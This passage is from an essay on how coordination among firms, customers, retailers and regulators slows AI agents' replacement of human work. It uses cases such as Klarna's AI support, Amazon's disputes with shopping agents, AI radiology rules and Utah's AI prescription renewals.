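Others were willing to give up control gradually. One participant compared the agent to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Another wanted the agent to challenge people when they were wrong. For these users, an agent's authority depends on the skill it has shown, so the two explanations partly overlap. The company that kept up with AI-written code by bypassing many of its human reviewers also gave up some control.

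The 80% figure combines waits for instructions, confirmation and a next step. It may not fall even if agents get much better, because employees can respond by running more of them. In the example with one person and several agents, a better measure of progress would be how much attention each round needs and what the person spends it on. Suppose the person spends a minute and a half of the two minutes answering the agent's questions and half a minute approving its work. Agents that never had to ask a question would raise the maximum from 30 rounds an hour to 120. Approval would then take up all of the person's time, so making agents more skilled would not raise the maximum further unless people also changed how they approved the work.

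Managers can keep authority over an agent without deciding every case separately. Suppose an agent asks a manager about every refund. The manager could tell it to pay anything under $100 and ask only about the rest. If 90% of refunds are below that amount, the agent waits a tenth as often, and the manager can still change the limit at any time. But managers can set such rules only for their own decisions. An agent that drafts a contract still has to wait for the customer to sign it.

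## Whether customers and regulators must move too

A firm cannot make a customer accept an agent's answer or a shop take an agent's order, and it cannot change a law that requires a doctor's signature. The resulting delays are due to coordination only if they would remain even with a flawless, fully trusted agent.

### Customers who want a person

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and resolved problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. The company also said repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff.

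Judging by the figures, most of these conversations seem to have been easy. 700 people each working 160 hours a month would have less than three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations, so the 11 minutes must have been mostly elapsed time rather than work, or staff must have handled several chats at once.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible shifts so that customers could always reach a person. The Polish article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) says that Klarna dismissed 700 workers and then found it needed experts for complicated cases, but the 700 was an estimate of how much work Klarna's AI assistant did, not a count of dismissals. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's service staff,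 so the effect on jobs is hard to see in the company's own headcount.

Klarna's later figures suggest that it never really retreated from AI. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people, 22% more than in its first month, and had saved $60 million. Klarna had added people for some cases while giving AI more of the total work. These are the company's own estimates, and it had reason to look efficient after listing its shares that September. It has since extended AI to other dealings with customers. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release from November, announced a waiting list for an assistant that finds products, buys them and handles returns.

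Klarna's customers did not have to switch together, because each could ask for a person without affecting anyone else's conversation. If a fifth of customers insist on a person, a company can still have agents serve the rest, whereas one unwilling party can block a switch that everyone has to make together. Most of the delay at Klarna came from the assistant's quality, since customers would have less reason to ask for a person if it could solve their complicated problems.

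Some people might still want to deal with a person for other reasons, but that preference can be weaker than companies expect. In Jabarian and Henkel's study of about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), 78% of those offered a choice of interviewer chose an AI voice agent over a human recruiter. Job applicants have more reason to be accommodating than a customer with a missing refund, so the share could be lower among customers.

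### Shops that must let the agent in

Klarna's new assistant and similar agents shop on a customer's behalf, so they need the shop's cooperation. A shop may refuse to deal with an agent that the customer is happy to use.

Amazon has refused AI shopping agents most openly. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the dispute, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

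The main question in the case was whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court considered the customers' permission insufficient without Amazon's. On August 4 an appeals court lifted the ban, holding that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it, rather than the assistant, accesses Amazon's computers. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

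After the ruling, shops can still block agents by technical means and enforce their terms of service. The ruling also depends on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, runs on computers in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A court could therefore decide that Meta, unlike Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

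Amazon blocked Muse that same month. It said Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without identifying itself, and that Meta had refused a request to leave Amazon out. Meta says the AI never sees the passwords customers store with it. Security is a reasonable concern with software that spends people's money, but TechSpot suggests another motive. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent doesn't look at ads the way a shopper does.

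Lost ad revenue could make blocking agents worthwhile even if they were perfectly safe. Suppose Amazon earns $5 on the goods in an average order and $10 from the ads the shopper sees. An order from an agent earns only the $5. If Amazon blocks agents, some of the agents' users will visit the site themselves and others will buy elsewhere. Amazon earns more by blocking agents unless more than two thirds of those users would buy elsewhere.

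That share depends on what other shops do. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* that Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed Muse. As more shops accept agents, customers whose agents cannot use Amazon have more alternatives, so refusing agents costs Amazon more. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to divide into camps, with those that sell advertising, like Amazon, on one side.

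Amazon has already allowed in an outside AI tool where it controls the terms. In September it released a plugin that brings its assistant for sellers into Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*). In November its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon might still readmit outside shopping agents (IT之家). Both suggest Amazon is bargaining over terms more than rejecting agents in principle.

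### Shared standards for checkout and payment

Shops and AI companies have also been writing common rules for agents' purchases. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. The agent sends the shop an order and a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop can decline the order, but if it accepts, it charges the customer and ships the goods as usual. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, includes signed records of what the customer authorized, which help settle who is responsible if the agent buys the wrong thing.

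In January 2026 Google and several retailers announced a broader standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Retail Media Breakfast Club, a podcast, lists Walmart, Target, Shopify and Wayfair among the companies that have adopted it, while Amazon has stayed out.

Shops and AI companies have been able to adopt payment standards one after the other, even though a shop gains nothing from supporting a standard that no agent uses. A shop can support several standards, and one large AI company using a standard is enough to make supporting it worthwhile. Agents can also shop without a standard by filling in the same web forms as people, as Muse did on Amazon before the block. This is slower and less reliable, and Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that some sites block agents because they mistake them for programs that copy content.

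An AI agent needs wider acceptance for errands that involve more shops. If shops that make 60% of sales accept the agent, it can complete 60% of orders that need one shop. It can complete only 22% of errands that need three particular shops, assuming each shop decides independently. Agents could therefore handle single purchases long before they could replace the work of someone who buys supplies from many sellers.

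### How many people shop through agents

Jassy blames slow adoption on the quality of the agents. In October he told analysts that few customers shop through agents because the experience is "still not great" (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). According to Customer Experience Dive, he has also said that outside agents lack a customer's shopping history and often get prices and product details wrong. If he is right, better agents would end the delay.

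Poor quality alone would not explain Amazon's block, since customers would avoid a bad agent anyway. Some of the errors may also result from the shops' refusal to cooperate, because an agent that cannot get a shop's data has to work out prices from web pages. Jassy has said that the two sides need a better experience and "a value exchange that makes sense for both parties."

By late October, less than two months after Muse launched, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than a quarter of its users shopped with it and that their average purchase exceeded $200. If everyone who set it up was a user, more than 2.5 million people shopped with it. Amazon's customers can already shop through an agent too, but only through Amazon's own, Alexa for Shopping. More than 400 million customers used it over the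 previous year, though many may only have asked it a question.

Amazon also reports that American customers who use its assistant spend 50% more per order. People planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help, so the assistant may have caused little of the difference.

The merchants' case is therefore a coordination constraint, but it does not require everyone to act at the same time. The largest shop can delay the use of agents in its own store, while customers and other shops go ahead without it.

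### The parties behind a radiologist's signature

A radiologist's report on a scan needs the consent of more parties than a purchase does. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. For AI to read scans without a doctor in the United States, each of these parties would have to accept it:

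| Party | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Authorize a product to report findings that no doctor has checked |
| State legislatures and medical boards | Allow a diagnosis that does not come from a licensed doctor |
| Medicare and private health insurers | Pay for a reading that no physician performed |
| Liability insurers | Cover mistakes in those readings |
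| Hospitals | Change their rules on who may sign a report and what happens after a mistake |

Most AI products the FDA has cleared for radiology assist doctors rather than replace them. Some move urgent scans to the front of the queue, which shortens the wait without changing who signs the report. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms.

By the end of 2025 the FDA listed more than 1,300 AI-enabled medical devices, over 1,000 of them in radiology, but radiologists' jobs had not suffered. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation. About 37,500 radiologists were treating Medicare patients in 2023, and the Neiman Health Policy Institute expects that number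 to rise by about a quarter by 2055 even if training programs do not grow.

These numbers do not show that the five parties protect radiologists, because Mousa gives other reasons. Many AI models are less accurate at hospitals that did not supply their training data, and most look for only a few conditions. In one study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Demand also grows when reading scans gets cheaper, as it did when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Newer models may overcome the limits on accuracy and range, but they would not remove the demand for scans or do the rest of the job.

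An eye test comes closer to isolating the delay caused by coordination. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading them. American doctors had no standard billing code for this kind of test until January 2021, and Medicare did not set a national payment rate until January 2022. The FDA's doubts about safety can explain little of the almost four-year wait for a national rate, because the agency had already accepted that the software was safe enough to work alone.

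The parties acted in turn, so their delays added up. Suppose five parties each take a year on average, with the exact time varying at random (exponentially, as in simple queueing models). If each starts when the previous one finishes, the whole process takes five years on average. If all five start together, it takes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 years

Starting together would more than halve the wait, even if no party worked faster. The earlier calculation multiplied five parties' chances of being ready on one date. That would be too pessimistic here, because a party that is not ready in January can still agree in June.

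The eye test remained uncommon even after every party had agreed to it. Wu and colleagues studied billions of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI tests of this kind by mid-2023. Clinics had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time for the test during a visit. These are mainly problems of cost and internal organization, which a regulator cannot solve.

### What a required signature does and does not prevent

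A law that requires a doctor to sign every report sets a minimum amount of human work, but that minimum can be well below what doctors do now. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but most mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. Requiring at least one reading for every woman limited the possible reduction to 50%, so the trial achieved most of it.

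In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI would have to save time within a reading. Suppose a scan takes a radiologist four minutes, and checking an AI's draft takes one. The same number of scans would then need a quarter of the reading time, and a doctor would still sign every report. Actual savings have been much smaller. In a 2025 study at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, AI drafts made radiologists about 15.5% faster at completing X-ray reports.

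A faster check may also be less accurate. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A required signature can therefore still add the delay of a human check without much of its protection. If AI became clearly more accurate than the doctors who check it, the safety argument for the signature would weaken, but doctors would still have to sign until the law changed.

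### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has shown how quickly one regulator can remove such a requirement. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax state rules for a company while it tests a product under supervision. In January 2026, when the law was less than two years old, the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health startup, that lets AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

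In Utah, an AI system can renew some prescriptions. The patient answers questions about their health and current drugs, and the system checks the prescription history. It then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and charges $4 per renewal. It cannot renew controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections, and it cannot start a new treatment.

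Doctors check the AI's first 250 renewals in each drug class before they reach the pharmacy. After that, the AI can issue renewals in that class by itself, and doctors review samples. The full check stays in place while trust is low and ends once there is a record to judge.

If doctors find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%. That would be reassuring for a drug whose misuse causes a mild rash but not for one that can cause internal bleeding. A drug class with 1,000 renewals a month would reach 250 in about a week, but one with 10 a month would take just over two years. Under the 2024 law, an agreement runs for up to a year with one possible extension, so rarer drugs might never leave the first stage.

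Doctronic's main evidence at launch was a comparison with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. Its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2% of them, or all but four, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 0.2% to 2%. The company tested its own product, and it tested urgent care, not renewals. The AI and the doctor could also agree and both be wrong. The first 250 renewals in each class are a better test, particularly if the reviewers also record cases where the AI should have renewed a drug but did not.

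Utah moved quickly partly because the arrangement needed few other parties. Patients pay the $4 themselves, so no health insurer had to create a billing code. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI, whereas some radiology policies exclude readings that no doctor has reviewed. Pharmacies receive a prescription much like any other. The legislature, the office, the company and its insurer acted in turn, without waiting for the whole health system to change.

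A skeptic could reply that renewals are the easiest part of prescribing. A doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the most dangerous drugs are excluded. Utah's waiver also does not apply in other states or override federal law, which separately controls the drugs the program leaves out. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs where the state permits it and the FDA has approved the system, but most of medicine still operates under rules written for human prescribers.

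Other states, however, do not have to move together. A company can offer renewals in each state as soon as that state allows them, and a cautious regulator can wait for Utah's results before deciding. That wait comes from doubts about safety, and good results would shorten it. The delay from coordination is the time a state then takes to change its rules. Utah's example suggests that this can take months where an office can already grant a waiver, and much longer where a legislature must act first.

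## Whether new and reorganized firms escape the constraint

If replacement is slow because existing staff and departments have to change together, companies that reorganize around AI should gain more than companies that only add tools. New companies should gain the most, because they have no old departments to change. In the two-manager example, a founder who controls both the tools and the organization could go straight to the arrangement that yields 130.

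### Companies that reorganized

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and AI start-ups. The interviewees described nearly 300 uses of AI. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for their variety, so the sample does not represent the economy. All the companies are Anthropic's customers, and those that tried AI and gave up are probably missing.

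The most valuable uses required the most organizational change, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the study. Companies created new roles, rebuilt approval processes, or shrank or rebuilt whole departments around AI. Tools that fitted into existing routines, such as assistants for making slides or answering quick questions about data, usually achieved little. The operations director of a hotel-services company explained that an individual employee has no authority to change how the work is done.

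Some companies removed hand-offs between colleagues by giving one person a whole workflow. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that had an agent check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

This pattern fits the view that organizations must change as a whole, but the causation could run the other way. Managers are more willing to reorganize a department or rebuild an approval process for a tool that already looks valuable than for a slide assistant. People who have put their colleagues through a reorganization also have a reason to call it a success.

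The tools that companies abandoned are more informative. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese account, reports that some companies built automation that worked but shelved it because staff objected, the work fell unevenly on different people, or the company had not made the other changes the automation needed. One law firm went back to its manual process. Better agents would not have helped much in these cases.

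Staff often had little to gain from cooperating. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that 55% of the AI uses raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% benefited employees directly. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so they could walk their dogs. Hiding saved time lowers pass-through even when nobody is waiting for a colleague.

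### What got in the way

AI Founders gives the number of times interviewees mentioned each obstacle, as the news site The Decoder read them from Anthropic's chart:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Skeptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Two of the three most common obstacles concern verification, which a company can speed up without getting several departments to change at once. In about 5% of uses, checking the AI's work took up all the time the AI had saved. Staff resistance is closer to the problem of getting departments to change together, although some of it may come from reviewers who object to having more to read.

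Customers and regulators account for only 17 of the 151 mentions, but this may understate their influence because the interviews were mostly about uses that companies had already attempted. If the law requires a radiologist's signature, a hospital might never try to replace its radiologists, and it would then have no such project to describe.

### Fewer hires instead of layoffs

Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI.

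A company that avoids layoffs can shrink only as fast as people leave. If 15% of the staff leave each year and the company replaces none of them, it still has about half its staff after four years. Even if agents took over most of the work in the first year, the payroll would take much longer to shrink to match. This delay comes from a choice about how to treat employees, and a company under more pressure could choose layoffs instead.

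Companies can end contracts with outside suppliers sooner than they can cut their own jobs, because they do not have to dismiss staff or redesign their work. Nine of the companies cut back on outside suppliers of services such as software development, customer support and legal work, and Faisal reports that offshore contractors were particularly affected. The resulting job losses occur at other companies, often in other countries, so a survey of employment at the companies that ended the contracts would not count them.

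### Deployments that companies revised

Even companies that are willing to reorganize may not know where to start. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, draws on interviews with executives at four companies that had ranked highly for their use of agents in the magazine's survey. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting its agents. Its chief information officer then decided that the count was uninformative and started looking at whole business processes instead. Salesforce, which sells business software, went from hundreds of agents to a few because, as one executive put it, "we chased too much all at once."

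From the start, Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and relied on the kinds of data that agents handle well. Its best result was with sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reported significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

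Freeport achieved this success after giving agents only one workflow in one product line, and its customers presumably still received ordinary invoices, so it did not need a joint switch like the one in the five-party example. This supports the view that agents can take over one chain of steps at a time.

Adobe, the fourth company, rebuilt the help desk that serves its more than 30,000 employees. It wanted to know what the saved time achieved, as well as how quickly agents closed requests. Adobe and Salesforce both sell agents, and *Fortune* was looking for companies that used agents heavily, so these stories were likely to be favorable.

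Other executives are less satisfied. Peck reports that one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Brian Elliott, an adviser at a workplace consulting firm, said that at almost every company, individuals had reported gains that did not appear in the company's results. An executive recruiter, whose firm profits when leaders are replaced, said that some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders because those leaders cannot manage the change. Such replacements would be one way to break a stalemate between managers.

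Reorganizing does not remove every obstacle these executives describe. Some banks have held back because they could be liable if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. A bank could put one manager in charge of every relevant department and still face that risk.

### What a broader survey finds

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

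On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from higher output and half from lower employment. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These answers are hard to compare with those of Anthropic's customers, two thirds of whom were already hiring less. The survey paper, revised in March 2026, covers three years, most of which came before agents could do much office work. Averages can also hide very large changes at a few firms. If 2% of firms reorganized and became 50% more productive while the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be only 1%.

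*Firm Data on AI* also finds that younger firms and more productive firms use AI more. This is consistent with new firms finding AI easier to adopt, but young firms may also be more common in industries where AI is useful, and a firm can use AI without giving it a workflow to run.

### An experiment with start-ups

Well-run companies may be more likely both to reorganize and to do well, so a fair test has to make otherwise similar companies use AI differently. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, did this in a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, all of which joined a training program run by the business school INSEAD. The program lasted three months, and half of the start-ups received an extra treatment, according to Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*.

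Both groups got AI credits, tools and sessions worth $25,000, along with weekly technical training, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the experiment. The treated group also attended workshops on how other firms had reorganized production around AI, and could take masterclasses with founders who had built their companies around it. The treatment was meant to help firms with what the researchers call the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in their production.

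The treated start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, particularly in product development and strategy. Blockchain News' *Startup AI Adoption Breakthrough*, which passes on the researchers' own summary, reports that they also earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the other group and needed 39% less capital. The gains were no larger for founders with a technical background, or for start-ups that were already doing well.

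The revenue figure is an average, so a few successes could dominate it. If 250 start-ups earned $10,000 each and three of them then earned an extra $750,000 apiece, the average would rise to $19,000 even if the other 247 gained nothing. The trial also varied both how much founders knew about AI and how strongly the program encouraged them to use it, according to its registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). Some founders may have done better because the program pushed them harder.

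The experiment is strong evidence that reorganizing around AI can benefit firms, but it does not show that the need to coordinate held the other start-ups back. They too had few people to align, few old routines to abandon and the same tools, yet they found fewer uses for AI. Some of the delay at large companies may therefore come from not knowing what to change, a problem that even a one-person company can have. That delay could end fairly quickly, since a few workshops made a difference and firms can copy one another's successes.

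The experiment also does not compare start-ups with established companies. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace productivity gains from AI to organization capital, the lasting, firm-specific knowledge that people build up by doing the work. Established companies may have an advantage because new firms start with very little of this knowledge, although some of what an established company knows may apply only to the old workflow.

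### What a start-up still has to wait for

A start-up can avoid internal meetings and approvals, but it still has to win customers. Suppose new firms' agents can do all the work from the first day, but customers in the market sign three-year contracts, a third of which end each year. If the new firms win half of the renewals and never lose a customer, they will serve half the market after three years. If they win only a fifth, they will not reach half until the tenth year.

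New firms also depend on regulators and suppliers. Doctronic needed Utah's permission before its AI could renew prescriptions. According to a Harvard article on the start-up experiment, a company that commits too early to one AI provider may find six months or a year later that it chose the wrong one. An established company can make the same mistake, but a start-up that has built its whole product on one model has more to rebuild.

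Some start-ups avoid competing with established companies by selling to them. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that building AI into the product is a primary way for start-ups to grow without large teams. Meyer, in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, describes one of their examples, FazeShift, whose agents handle accounts receivable (the money customers owe a company). A traditional software company selling the same result would need many more people to set up rules for each customer's unusual cases and handle whatever the software could not.

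A company that buys such a service does not have to work out how to reorganize its accounts department around agents. It can hand over the work and check the results, as it would with a contractor. Old firms could therefore replace human work faster, even if none of them lost customers to new firms. The buyer would still have to decide what the agents may do and connect them to its records, so some coordination would remain.

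### Whether new firms are displacing old ones

If new firms were displacing old ones, their share of sales would keep rising in the industries where agents do the most work, and more of the older firms there would shrink or close. Productivity figures for a whole industry cannot show whether this is happening. Suppose an industry has 100 workers, and new firms produce 200 units per worker throughout:

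| | Share of workers in new firms | Output per worker in old firms | Output per worker in the industry | New firms' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 100 | 110 | 18% |
| New firms displace old ones | 30% | 100 | 130 | 46% |
| Old firms reorganize | 10% | 122 | 130 | 15% |

Productivity rises by the same amount in the last two rows, but new firms gain a large share of the market in one and lose a little share in the other. Economists need each firm's sales, employment and age to tell the two cases apart.

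Official statistics are not well suited to showing whether new firms escape the constraint. The US Census Bureau's annual figures on firms' entry and exit cover only businesses with paid employees, so they would leave out a founder who runs a business with agents and no staff. They also appear after a long delay. The bureau publishes monthly data on applications to start a business, but many applicants never hire anyone.

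The financial results of large companies offer an indirect clue. Peck cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Revenue per worker should have risen if these companies had reorganized successfully on a large scale, and their margins should have fallen if new firms were widely undercutting them.

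Neither seems to have happened yet at the largest companies. Small accounting and design firms could be losing customers to new competitors without any effect on the S&P 500. Margins can also stay flat despite real savings, because competitors that all cut their costs may pass the savings on as lower prices.

Even good figures on entry and exit could be misread. When an established company buys a successful start-up, the start-up disappears as an independent firm and the buyer's market share holds steady or grows, but the start-up's way of working may replace the buyer's.
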